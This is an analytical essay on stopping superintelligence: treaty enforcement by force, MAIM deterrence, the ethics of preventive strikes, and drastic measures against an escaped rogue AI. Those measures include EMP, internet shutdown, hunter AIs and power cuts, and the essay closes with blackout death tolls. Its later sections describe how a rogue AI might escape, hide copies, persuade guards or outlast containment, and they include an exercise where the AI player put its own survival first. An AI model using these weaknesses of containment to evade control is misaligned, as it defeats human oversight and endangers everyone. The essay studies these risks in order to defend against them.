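Article XII of the draft would let a member country take *Protective Actions* if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or imminently intended to. The target could be a government or a private group, whether or not it had joined the agreement. Permitted actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware or on facilities that directly support its use.

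Several limits apply:

- Except in an emergency, countries must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council.
- The action must be necessary and proportionate.
- The attacker must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.
- It may not use the action to take territory or resources, or to change a government.
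- It must stop once the threat has gone.

In return, other members promise not to retaliate. An Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and could call for sanctions against a country that abused the article.

Arms-control treaties often leave this kind of enforcement unstated. Scher and colleagues state it explicitly because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, especially against a government that wrongly believes a hastily built superintelligence would serve its interests. Stating the threat also lets them set limits on it. Other parts of the draft should make mistakes less likely. A country under suspicion would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours if the Council called for them.

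The protection for bystanders is rather weak. Members must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", so a commander could decide that limiting harm was impractical. The Council would also start with only two members, the United States and China, so each would help judge its own strikes.

A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The other members could still attack it if it later pursued superintelligence. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

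Scher and colleagues point to several precedents for Protective Actions. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm, which came to light in 2010, to wreck centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that states are willing to use force this way, but they are poor evidence that force solves the problem, since the sabotage did not make the bombing unnecessary. Scher and colleagues also accept that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement they propose.

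### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival powers will threaten each other's AI projects even without a formal agreement. A country that races to build a superintelligence endangers every other country if it loses control of the system, and may be able to dominate them if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way, and they can probably do so, because AI projects are easy to sabotage. The country can foresee this, so it has little reason to race.

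They call this situation *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged the nuclear powers from attacking each other. Their example of an escalation ladder has five rungs:

| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model's weights, quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
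| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, disrupting data centres or the power plants that serve them |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres at once, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to be stable because a country could not protect its project well enough to escape the threat. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and hackers or disloyal employees could still do so once it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

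Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to stay stable on its own. Governments would have to make the escalation ladder clear to each other, so that nobody mistook sabotage for the start of a war. They would also have to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building data centres far from cities, which would protect bystanders from a missile strike on a data centre but would help them less if the attacker hit a power plant that also served a city.

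The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than it looks. A country that launches nuclear missiles can expect its own destruction, whereas a country caught racing may lose a training run and some chips, which it can replace. Secrecy also weakens deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable, which makes sabotage easy to disguise as an ordinary fault. This helps the saboteur avoid retaliation, but developers who think they have a software bug won't be deterred from trying again.

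MAIM also differs from the draft agreement in that a country could wreck its rival's project and carry on with its own, while members of the agreement would have to accept the same limits they enforced on others. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will encourage inspections, and they don't want it to last for decades. They also think countries would break a treaty that had no threat of force behind it, so the two proposals may depend on each other.

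### Preventive and pre-emptive force

*Pre-emptive force* responds to an attack that is about to happen, while *preventive force* responds to a danger that may arise later. Most writers on the ethics of war allow some pre-emption but are far more suspicious of prevention. After British forces destroyed an American steamer in 1837, the American secretary of state Daniel Webster argued that self-defence was justified only when the need for it was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Walzer is more permissive and would let a country strike first if its enemy plainly meant to harm it and was actively preparing to, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger.

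Most of the measures in Article XII would be preventive by either standard, although the article calls them pre-emptive. A country training a large model isn't about to attack anyone with it. It may not want to harm anyone, and it may never build a superintelligence.

Preventive force is harder to justify partly because it relies on a forecast. An army massing at a border is good evidence that it will soon attack, but there is no comparable evidence of what an AI that doesn't exist yet will intend. There is also usually time to try something else. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and neither the Soviet Union nor China has used a nuclear weapon in war. Luck may have had a lot to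 do with that, but the preventive strikes could have killed a huge number of people to avert a war that didn't happen anyway.

The best reply to the imminence requirement is that imminence matters mainly as a sign that force is necessary. Suppose a kidnapper tells his captive that he will kill her next week, and tonight is her only chance to overpower him. She needn't wait until he attacks. If people can stop a superintelligence only before it exists, their last chance will also come before the danger is imminent. This is a good argument for relaxing the requirement, but the captive knows what the kidnapper intends and that she won't get another chance. Governments would know neither, and they could describe almost any new data centre as their last chance to act. They should therefore need unusually strong evidence of the danger before using force when it isn't imminent.

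*Just cause* is easier to establish, because a developer can wrong people by endangering them, even without wanting to hurt them. Before the first atomic test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. A project with a 10% chance of killing everyone would be more than 30,000 times as risky, and other countries would be fully entitled to object.

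But the 10% is a matter of opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at everything, so most gave a lower figure. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objects that Yudkowsky wants people to fear a hypothetical catastrophe more than the war his remedy might start. His supporters can answer that everyone would be dead by the time the evidence was conclusive. That is a strong reason to gain time with inspections and limits on training, but a weaker reason to start bombing, because governments can reverse inspections and limits if the fear turns out to be unfounded.

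### Whether force would be the last resort

Bombing is unnecessary if governments would stop racing voluntarily. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when they would, using a model in which two countries each choose to race or pause. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and C is the harm from that catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely.

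Whether a country prefers racing to pausing depends heavily on C, which is how bad it considers extinction relative to how good it considers victory. In a simplified case, a country that races has a 15% chance of catastrophe and otherwise wins. If it values winning at 1 and a pause by both sides at 0.5, the expected value of racing is 0.85 − 0.15C, which is below 0.5 when C is more than about 2.3. A government that thought extinction even three times as bad as victory was good would prefer to pause.

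In the full model, the result also depends on how far ahead the leader is and how much the winner gains. If both countries fear catastrophe enough, both pause and force is unnecessary. In other cases, each would pause if it could trust the other, so inspections are likely to help more than threats. Sometimes the leader would pause but the country behind would race to overtake it, and this is where threatening force is most clearly useful. If both fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race, and neither can credibly claim to be attacking the other for the sake of humanity.

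A country might attack the United States because it fears that American AI will threaten its survival. Patell and Guest (2026) suggest in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the United States could reduce this danger by committing not to use powerful AI in that way. But this promise would face Fearon's commitment problem, because the United States might have reason to break it once it became more powerful. American leaders could also change, or become more ambitious as their power grew.

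Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't help much, because an aggressive government would pay the same amount to avoid an attack while it built up its strength. Patell and Guest see more promise in having the United States put valuable assets in escrow, which it would forfeit if it broke its promise. The United States could also build AI systems that refused to help violate another country's sovereignty, although rivals would struggle to confirm that it had no secret systems without that safeguard.

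These measures might still be enough. Rivals may doubt that AI could give anyone such dominance, or that the United States would abuse it, so modest reassurance could keep them from starting a war. But a promise of restraint addresses only the fear of domination. It doesn't reassure a government that expects its rival to lose control of the AI. Shared safety research, which Rendall and colleagues recommend, might reassure such a government. They note that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to have an accident.

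### Who could authorise it

An attack on a country that had joined the agreement would at least enforce rules it had accepted. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* because Yudkowsky would attack even countries that had never signed. The objection is serious because two governments can't normally impose a rule on a third and then bomb it for breaking that rule. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but the Charter refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack.

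Supporters can rightly reply that refusing to sign doesn't give a country the right to risk everyone else's lives, but this doesn't settle who may stop it. The Security Council is the obvious authority, but the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, can each veto any use of force against themselves. An agreement that nearly every country had joined would have much more authority than one between two superpowers, particularly if the accused country got a hearing before anyone attacked it.

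Governments might also use safety as a pretext for an attack. Destroying a rival's chips would give the attacker a great military and economic advantage even if it took no territory. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, and report that much of the lobbying behind the idea comes from the American technology industry. They compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in the outcome exaggerated a foreign threat. Officials deciding whether to strike might therefore be relying on people who would profit from one. The draft's requirement to publish reasons would help, and so would a rule that a country may attack only if inspectors have confirmed that it is observing the same limits.

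### The risk of starting a war

China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over something that looks as harmless as a data centre, especially if its leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government might risk war if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war with China.

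Yudkowsky accepted this danger in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wanted nuclear-armed allies to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs, though he did not propose using nuclear weapons. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 2 billion people, and a strike on a rival's data centre has a 5% chance of starting one. The strike would then cause 100 million deaths on average, even if nobody was in the building. Counting only the 8.2 billion people now alive, it would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than 1.2 percentage points to be worthwhile.

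If the project had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the strike would have to remove about an eighth of the danger to do more good than harm. If the chance was 1%, the strike would do more harm than good even if it removed all of the danger. Removing most of the danger would be difficult, because destroying one project doesn't stop the next. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

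A threat that nobody has to carry out would avoid these costs, which is the main attraction of both the draft agreement and MAIM. But a threat deters only if the other side believes it, and governments may have to take real risks to make it credible.

### The benefits that a halt would postpone

Even a halt that never led to armed force would do some harm. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that theirs would mean giving up useful AI abilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. Some of the losses would fall on people who had no say, such as patients waiting for a treatment that better AI might have found sooner.

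Nobody knows how large these losses would be. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay put the risk of ruin at about 1% and suggested that restrictions could cause hundreds of millions to a billion avoidable deaths by delaying life-extending medicine. A 1% chance of losing everyone alive today means 82 million expected deaths, so on those figures the halt would do more harm than good. At a 10% risk, the expected loss is 820 million and the two tolls are close. But the figure of a billion is very speculative. About 60 million people die each year, so AI would have to postpone nearly every death for more than 16 years to save that many.

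The draft would also preserve some of the benefits, since researchers could still build specialised AI for medicine. A halt would only delay the other benefits, whereas extinction would end them permanently. That won't comfort someone who dies during the delay. She is much like a bystander in a blackout, though her loss is far less certain and nobody could identify her beforehand.

### Early and late action compared

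| | Stopping a project early | Containing an escaped superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **People in direct danger** | Staff and people living nearby | Everyone who depends on the networks or power |
| **Possible deaths** | Perhaps none to hundreds in a strike, but billions if it starts a nuclear war | Up to hundreds of millions or more |
| **Wider losses** | AI's benefits, postponed for everyone | Medical care, water, food supplies and trade |
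| **Evidence of danger** | A forecast about a system that nobody has built | The behaviour of a system that has escaped |

If a strike could not start a war, acting early would be far better than containing a superintelligence later. A strike like the one on Vemork might kill two dozen or so people, or nobody if the attacker warned the staff first. The people most affected would be those who ran the project and could have stopped it, rather than patients on ventilators in another country.

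But force that does so little harm is too easy to justify. If a strike killed 1,000 people and carried no risk of war, it would pass the expected-harm test by cutting the chance of extinction by as little as one in 8 million. The evidence is also weakest at the stage when force seems least harmful, so governments using this test could bomb data centres because of a rumour, much as Häggström's imaginary president might attack Germany.

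If a strike had a 1% chance of causing a nuclear war that killed 2 billion people, it would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.24 percentage points to offset the expected deaths. If the chance of war was 20%, the expected deaths would be 400 million, the same as in the earlier blackout example. Bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centre is therefore not clearly less harmful than drastic containment, even though the strike targets one small building and the blackout covers continents.

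Early force is much easier to defend when it carries little risk of war. The easiest case to defend is a government closing a dangerous project on its own territory, where it can send police and inspectors instead of missiles. Most leading AI development happens in the United States and China, so the two governments could stop most of the projects that worry Yudkowsky without attacking anyone. Seizing smuggled chips or secretly sabotaging a training run would be riskier, but still far less dangerous than an airstrike.

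Early action would also have to keep working, which could require repeated strikes. If each strike carried a 1% risk of nuclear war, ten would carry a total risk of nearly 10%. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build a superintelligence on widely available hardware, leaving no conspicuous building to watch or destroy. A single hidden project could then force officials to make the choice that early action was meant to avoid.

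## Whether drastic measures would stop the system

Officials facing an escaped superintelligence would need to estimate s, the amount by which a drastic measure would cut the chance of catastrophe. The earlier values of 20 and 5 percentage points were only illustrations. Nobody can measure the real value, because nobody has had to stop such a system, but engineers know a good deal about the hardware and networks it would run on.

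Vermeer's RAND study examines three measures: high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a global internet shutdown, and AI tools built to fight the rogue AI. He chose them because each might reach the whole world, and because the United States might be able to use them at short notice without other countries' help. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. He also left out missile strikes, which he thought would be hard to carry out globally. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by another RAND researcher, supports him on this, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

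Vermeer used published engineering work, rather than experiments of his own, to list what would have to be true for each measure to succeed. This is a good way to find a plan's weak points, but officials can't use it to judge how likely the plan is to work. He also assumed that the system can act in the physical world and keep itself running without human maintenance, so his conclusions may be too pessimistic about stopping weaker systems.

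### Nuclear explosions in space

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) begins with a very brief, intense burst, which is the main danger to electronics. Effects similar to lightning follow, then a slower pulse interacts with the Earth's magnetic field and can do catastrophic damage to power grids.

The initial burst creates high voltages in anything that conducts electricity. At its strongest it reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, so even a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components connected to it. Longer wires pick up more. Using a bigger bomb doesn't help much, because the burst's strength levels off above a certain bomb size.

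Buildings weaken the burst. Windowless metal walls cut it to a tenth, which would leave 50 volts in the same antenna. Concrete and brick block less but still a significant amount. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity. Large data centres, which might be the main targets, are therefore probably harder to damage than a laptop in a home.

The strongest part of the pulse also covers a small area. One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area would receive less than half the peak strength. Fields above three-quarters of the peak would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States at this strength, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. At that rate, covering all of the world's land would take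 about 1,500. The attacker would also have to wait between explosions for the atmosphere to recover, and nobody knows how long that would take. An AI that survived the first few might use the time to prepare for the rest.

Vermeer lists four assumptions that must all hold for HEMP to be worth using:

- The pulse disables the equipment. This is so uncertain that the only way to find out may be to set one off.
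- There are enough suitable warheads and ways to deliver them. Vermeer assumes there would be enough for a short list of targets, but a worldwide attack would probably take hundreds.
- The pulse hurts the AI more than it hurts humanity's ability to respond. An AI with shielded robots or good backups could recover while people had no computers, phones or electricity to fight it with.
- No nuclear power mistakes the explosions for an attack and retaliates. Even allies might, without a credible explanation beforehand.

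He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially for a worldwide attack. Even if each had an independent 60% chance of holding, the chance of all four would be about 13%, so s could be no more than 13 percentage points. The fourth assumption is the most dangerous, because if it fails there is a nuclear war as well as a rogue AI. With a 40% chance of a war that killed 2 billion people, the attack would cause 800 million expected deaths on top of the 400 million from the blackout. The break-even value of s would then be nearly 15 points even if the threat was certainly real, which is above the 13-point maximum, so the attack would fail the test.

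Vermeer thinks HEMP might do little to computers inside buildings but still disrupt the electricity grid that the AI relies on. The attack would then work mainly by causing a blackout, which would also cause most of the harm to bystanders. A government can black out its own territory without nuclear weapons, and could restore the power much more easily afterwards. The main reason to use HEMP instead would be to black out countries that had refused to do it themselves, some of which might have nuclear weapons. If all the nuclear powers agreed to act, they would have little need for HEMP.

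### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and to keep existing copies from coordinating. A shutdown would be difficult because the internet has no centre. About 200,000 separately managed networks pass traffic to one another, and each sets its own routes. A small group of very large companies carries traffic between the rest, and if nearly all of them stopped at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. A major outage in 2020 started at one such company, so serious disruption is possible. But Vermeer expects that most of these companies are outside the United States, which would have to gain control of nearly all of them at about the same time. Monitoring systems might also detect the change and automatically reverse it. Even if the shutdown worked, smaller networks could still connect to each other, and a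 capable AI might set up its own routes through them.

The system that turns website names into numerical addresses is more centralised. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of it, nine of them based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer thinks this system may be easier to shut down, but the root servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many other servers keep their own records. Most look-ups would probably continue to work for about a day. After that, people could not find most websites, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly, so the shutdown would probably harm bystanders more than the AI.

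Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder for an AI to get around, but Vermeer thinks a complete disconnection couldn't be done quickly enough to be useful. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Thousands of people would have to disconnect equipment at hundreds of sites, and nearly every government would have to agree. Satellites and companies' private links would remain. But traffic is very unevenly distributed, so closing a fairly small number of sites would slow most of it and might cut off some regions entirely.

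A partial shutdown that slowed the internet could make it very hard for a large model to spread while barely affecting communication between copies that already existed. If the model's weights took up one terabyte, sending a copy would take a little over two hours at a billion bits per second, but about three months at a million. A short written instruction would still arrive in a fraction of a second at the slower speed. Gruetzemacher also thinks that officials could disrupt an AI without a complete shutdown, although he expects that it would still spread to some extent.

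Shutting down the internet would also take it away from people, who would need it to compare evidence, send instructions to technicians and organise the search for copies. Officials who hadn't set up another way to communicate might lose more ability to coordinate than the AI did.

### Fighting the AI with other AI systems

Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than HEMP or an internet shutdown, but they are still highly speculative. He discusses two. *Digital vermin*, an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A *hunter/killer AI* would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

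Vermin would have to break into computers and keep rewriting themselves to survive there, since the AI would be trying to remove them. Ideally they would have a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards, but the AI might find the switch and use it first. Vermeer suggests that people might do without one if stopping the AI was urgent enough. They might then be unable to remove the vermin. Vermin would also endanger bystanders, because a program that fills up a computer to keep an AI out will also slow whatever a hospital or power company is running on it.

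A hunter/killer AI would be more selective. It might also have the important advantage of more computing power, because officials could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only what it could steal. But Vermeer worries that the hunter could not be both effective and controllable. It might be too slow to catch an unrestricted opponent if people had to approve its decisions, and letting it act freely might mean losing control of it as well.

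This risk could cancel much of the benefit. Suppose a hunter would cut the chance that the rogue AI kills everyone from 50% to 30%, but would have a 10% chance of killing everyone itself if the rogue AI did not. The total risk would then be 37%, so s would be 13 percentage points instead of 20. Officials should also be suspicious of anyone who is very confident that the hunter is safe, because the developers of the rogue AI were presumably confident too.

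Timing is also difficult, because a hunter needs computers, electricity and some way to reach its target, and drastic containment would take these away. Vermeer sketches an order that starts with AI tools, then moves to an internet shutdown to limit further spread, with HEMP as the absolute last resort. Gruetzemacher would use the tools mainly after containment, because they can't cut an AI off from its infrastructure as quickly as a shutdown can. Gruetzemacher's order seems better against an AI that is spreading fast. But technicians would then have to carry the hunter to disconnected machines or build a clean network for it, and either would take time while bystanders went without services.

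### Removing the AI before the power returns

All of Vermeer's internet measures would contain the AI without neutralising it, so officials would have to maintain the shutdown until they found every copy that could restart the system.

An almost perfect search would not be good enough. If searchers found 99.9% of 100,000 copies, 100 would remain. To have a 95% chance of finding them all, the searchers could have no more than about a 1 in 2 million chance of missing any given copy, assuming that their mistakes were independent. The task would be easier if most copies were incomplete or could run only on rare hardware that officials could check by hand. But officials would struggle to tell when they had finished, because they would see no activity whether the AI was hiding or gone.

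Officials who waited for certainty might therefore never end the shutdown. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a copy has survived, each month of searching halves that chance, and a surviving copy would have a 10% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people. The first month would avert 205 million deaths on average, and the benefit would halve every month after that. If the shutdown killed 20 million people a month, officials should stop after four months, because the fifth would avert only about 13 million deaths. There would still be about a 3% chance that a copy had survived. If monthly deaths rose as supplies ran out, they should stop sooner. The assumption that each month halves the chance is generous, since an AI might hide so well that more searching achieved very little.

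Officials could reduce the harm done while they wait by replacing a harmful measure with a milder one. Gruetzemacher suggests that if they had cut the power to stop the AI, they could disconnect the networks before restoring it. People would get heating and water back, while any surviving copies of the AI would remain isolated. He also wants computers to restart in a restricted "safe mode" until technicians have checked them. These precautions might allow much of the economy to recover before the AI was fully neutralised, although a society without networks for years would still lose a great deal.

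An exercise in Washington used a scenario from *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of rapid AI progress. The players included prominent AI experts and current or former government officials. When an AI openly went rogue, the players shut AI down internationally and unplugged the servers. This took several months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end they largely agreed that it would find some way to regain power, so they had lost. They had also disconnected all the other AI systems that might have helped them fight it.

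The exercise is weak evidence that a real shutdown would fail. No AI had to survive on a handful of computers or escape from them, and the players lost because they judged that it would manage both. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, an account of another exercise based on *AI 2027*, reports that dice rolls helped decide the outcome. The rules also told the person playing the AI to put the AI's survival ahead of humanity's good. Exercises like these show what their designers and players assumed about AI, and different assumptions could have produced a victory. The delay is probably the most useful lesson from the Washington exercise, since months of negotiation and unplugging would also give a real AI time to hide.

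### Physical limits and what they can prevent

Some researchers think that people could stop even a superintelligence, because it would still be bound by the laws of physics. Geist and Moon developed a framework for identifying such limits in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (RAND, 2025). Vermeer and Heitzenrater apply the idea to security in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025). They hypothesize that people can build safeguards that rely on an AI's limits in computation, information and control of the physical world. They don't expect these safeguards to be perfect, but hope they will slow the AI down, force it to use more resources and make it easier to detect.

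Their main example is a secret message from Alice to Bob that an AI called AIvan wants to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob add defences. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals and adopt codes that should resist quantum computers. Finally they use a *one-time pad*, a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. To send the digit 4, Alice might add a random key digit, such as 9, and send only the last digit of the total, 3. However intelligent AIvan is, it can't work out the original digit from the 3, because without the key every digit from 0 to 9 is still equally likely.

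AIvan could still try to trick someone into handing over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is unreliable and may expose the attacker, especially if several people have to approve an action. If five guards decided independently and an AI had a 50% chance of persuading each one, it would have only about a 3% chance of persuading them all. With a 90% chance for each guard, that would rise to about 59%. But the guards' decisions might not be independent, since a fake emergency could fool all five at once.

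AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that tiny uncertainties in chaotic systems grow until they affect large events, and that quantum physics makes it impossible to remove them all. An AI therefore couldn't predict everything that might happen during a takeover or a blackout. This could make a cautious AI hesitate, but people have won many wars without knowing exactly how they would go.

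The forum post *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try* argues, in reply to Vermeer and Heitzenrater, that human attackers have already beaten many of the safeguards the two rely on. The Stuxnet worm reached computers that had no internet connection, and people can be manipulated into bypassing shielding or codes. The post also questions whether anyone could protect all the weapons, water supplies, vehicles and power stations that an AI might attack, particularly if AI improved faster than engineers could work. An AI that made new scientific discoveries might not need to attack any of the protected systems. The post still supports trying to protect them, because defences at the point of attack would help against a dangerous AI no matter who built it.

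Even where a limit exists, it may be too far away to help. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software could increase effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently software uses it, about 10 trillion times before reaching physical limits, and better chips about a million times. Some problems become so much harder as they grow that no computer can solve large versions exactly, but *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that an AI doesn't need exact solutions to outperform people, and that a small advantage in intelligence can have large effects.

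These replies are convincing against the claim that physics will keep an AI weak. They are less convincing against carefully chosen safeguards such as the one-time pad, a form of encryption that no amount of computing power can break. But a one-time pad only protects messages, and can't remove an AI from a stolen laptop. The most useful physical limit for containment is that every computer needs electricity, but this only helps if the AI can't stop people from cutting the power.

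Gruetzemacher proposes that power stations and grids keep manual shutdown controls that no cyberattack could bypass, and that restarting them require at least two people to be physically present. Robots would stop unless they regularly received coded permission from a system under human control, and their hardware would enforce this so that an AI couldn't remove the requirement by changing the software. These measures could make a blackout possible where an AI would otherwise have taken control of the switches, though they wouldn't make the blackout less harmful. Engineers would have to install them before the AI escaped, and it is unclear who would pay for or manage such a large project.

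### Which systems could plausibly be stopped

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) says an emergency shutdown would be relatively straightforward if the AI were still confined to data centres, but may not be feasible at all once it has spread widely across personal computers. Even shutting it down in data centres might not be very easy because, as Vox points out, models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several at once. But data centres are large, use a lot of electricity and can't move, so governments that worked together could probably close a great many of them. Closing them would be a drastic measure if enough people relied on them, but it would do far less harm than cutting off electricity to whole regions.

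If the AI had reached personal computers, the effect of a network shutdown would depend on how much hardware each copy needed. Suppose a copy needs a terabyte of memory and a typical laptop has 16 gigabytes. More than 60 laptops would have to work together and constantly exchange data, which would be very slow over home connections. Cutting those connections would stop the copy immediately, even if nobody knew where the laptops were. But if the AI could shrink itself to fit on one laptop, a shutdown might leave millions of isolated copies running. They would probably be less capable, and most couldn't coordinate, but officials would have to keep the networks off or find every copy.

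An AI's software might also become more efficient, which would make it harder to contain. If it became 1,000 times more efficient, a system that had needed 10,000 specialised chips would need only 10. Officials might then have to search every office with a server room instead of a few huge buildings. Limiting AI research before an escape would reduce this risk, and so would stopping the AI before it had time to improve itself.

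It also matters whether the AI needs people. An AI that relied on human technicians, fuel deliveries and chip factories would gradually lose capacity during a long blackout as its machines broke down. Its human opponents would suffer too, but the AI couldn't simply wait for them to starve. An AI with its own robots, factories and protected power supply could. None of the measures in Vermeer's study would be likely to stop it, and a blackout might mostly hurt the people fighting it.

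Drastic measures are therefore most likely to work against an AI that has spread too far to be stopped by switching off a few known sites, but that still needs a lot of connected hardware maintained by people. Closing data centres and restricting networks in many countries at once would be the most promising approach, with regional power cuts in reserve. HEMP would add little except where a government refused to cooperate, where it would also be most likely to start a war. An AI might also be this vulnerable only briefly. Vermeer recommends that countries plan and coordinate beforehand, because rapid local and national shutdowns could then replace a single global measure that probably wouldn't work. Without such plans, officials might spend the whole time the AI was vulnerable negotiating over who should switch off what.

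## What losing power and networks would do to people

The earlier examples mostly assumed, for illustration, that drastic containment would kill 400 million bystanders. Records of real outages are a better starting point, but all of those outages were smaller than the blackout officials might order, and some came with storms that would have killed people anyway.

Researchers estimate a blackout's death toll by using earlier years to work out how many people would have died without it, then subtracting that number from the actual deaths to get the *excess deaths*. They do this because death certificates are a poor guide to indirect deaths. If someone's heart fails on the stairs because the lift has no power, the certificate will usually just give heart failure as the cause. The excess includes such deaths but doesn't show which ones they were, and normal variation in mortality can hide a small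 toll or create a false one.

### Deaths in four real blackouts

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, which lasted about ten hours, is the clearest case of what losing power does by itself, because the weather was mild and there was no storm. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) used the most accurate of three statistical models, trained on deaths in 22 regions from 2010 to 2024, to predict deaths without a blackout. By the end of 30 April, Spain had 167 more deaths than predicted (95% range 28 to 300). Officials had confirmed seven deaths from the blackout. Women aged 85 or over accounted for 98 of the 167. Portugal had no clear increase.

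Over the whole week, Spain's excess shrank to 72 deaths, and the range (202 fewer to 319 more) easily included zero. Some of the victims may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway, or the difference may be due to chance. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, used Spain's official monitoring system and found an excess of 147 deaths over three days, but 11 of the 162 days they compared had a larger excess. The blackout probably killed between a handful and a few hundred people in a country of nearly 50 million.

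New York's blackout of August 2003, which lasted into a second day of hot weather, was deadlier for its size. Anderson and Bell (2012) compared deaths during the blackout with records from 1987 to 2005, adjusting for weather and season. They found that accidental deaths more than doubled and deaths from disease rose by 25%, for a total of about 90 excess deaths in a city of eight million. Mortality then stayed slightly high for the rest of the month, whereas it would have dipped if the blackout had only killed people who were days from death.

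In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas coincided with widespread power cuts that lasted for days. BuzzFeed News (2021) estimated 702 excess deaths in a single week, excluding deaths from COVID-19, with a range of 426 to 978. The Texas Tribune (2022) reported the state's final count as 246. Cold kills people even when the heating works, so some of the 702 might have died if the power had stayed on. But BuzzFeed found no spike in deaths in neighbouring states that had the same storm without widespread outages, according to KUT (2021), a Texas radio station. This is decent but inconclusive evidence that the power cuts caused most of the deaths. BuzzFeed's method also found no clear rise in deaths from Hurricane Harvey, which killed about 100 people in Texas in 2017, so it could have missed a similar toll in the neighbouring states.

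Nursing homes allow a closer comparison, since some lose power and others keep it in the same storm. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that after Hurricane Irma hit Florida in 2017, residents of homes that lost power had a death rate roughly 25% higher in the first week and 10% higher over 30 days. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* found a slightly higher death rate in the 231 of 1,174 Texas homes that reported losing power or water in the 2021 storm. The homes that lost power may also have had the worst weather, so even these comparisons are imperfect.

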